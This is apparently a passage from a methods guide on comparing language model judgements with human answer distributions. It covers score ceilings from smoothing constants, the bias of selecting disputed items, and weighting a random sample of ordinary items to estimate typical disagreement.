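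The latent score cannot recover information missing from the ratings. Maia Polo and colleagues add a small constant, such as 0.01, to every probability so that none is zero. With two options and a constant of 0.01, the score cannot exceed ln 101, or about 4.6. A judge with a gap of 8 and one with a gap of 12 would both score about 4.6. The method helps correct for differences in rating habits across varied items, but an evaluator still needs choices between more closely matched options to distinguish very strong preferences.

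### When choosing difficult items biases the result

Selecting items on which people and the model disagreed in a pilot makes the model look worse than it is, partly because some of those disagreements arose by chance. Suppose people and a model both split evenly on each of 1,000 items, and a pilot collects 20 answers per item from each side. If the evaluator keeps the 100 items with the largest differences, their average TVD in the pilot will be about 0.32. With new answers to those items, it will fall to about 0.13, the noise floor for samples of that size. The evaluator should therefore never report the pilot answers as the result.

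Collecting new answers does not help if the selected items really are unusual. If the true TVD is 0.02 on 900 items and 0.50 on the other 100, the overall average is 0.068. An evaluator who keeps only the 100 will correctly measure 0.50, but this is not the model's typical distance from people. The same caution applies to small sets of items designed to test a theory. One part of *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) measures how often 25 people agreed with the models on ten preselected pairs of moral profiles. That design can test the effects the pairs were chosen for, but it cannot estimate agreement on moral judgements in general.

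Selecting items on which people are divided avoids using the model's answers, but it still penalises very consistent models, even those with the same threshold as people. In the lives example, suppose the model's threshold were also 2 to 1 but its steepness remained 4. At a ratio of 2.8 to 1, 68% of people and 88% of the model's answers would favour the larger group, and the TVD of 0.20 would come entirely from the model's greater consistency.

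An evaluator can avoid most of this bias by setting the range of values before seeing the model's answers and reporting every item in that range. To also estimate typical disagreement, the evaluator can add a random sample of ordinary items and weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the test includes every difficult item but only one in ten of the others, each ordinary item should count ten times as much as a difficult one in the average.
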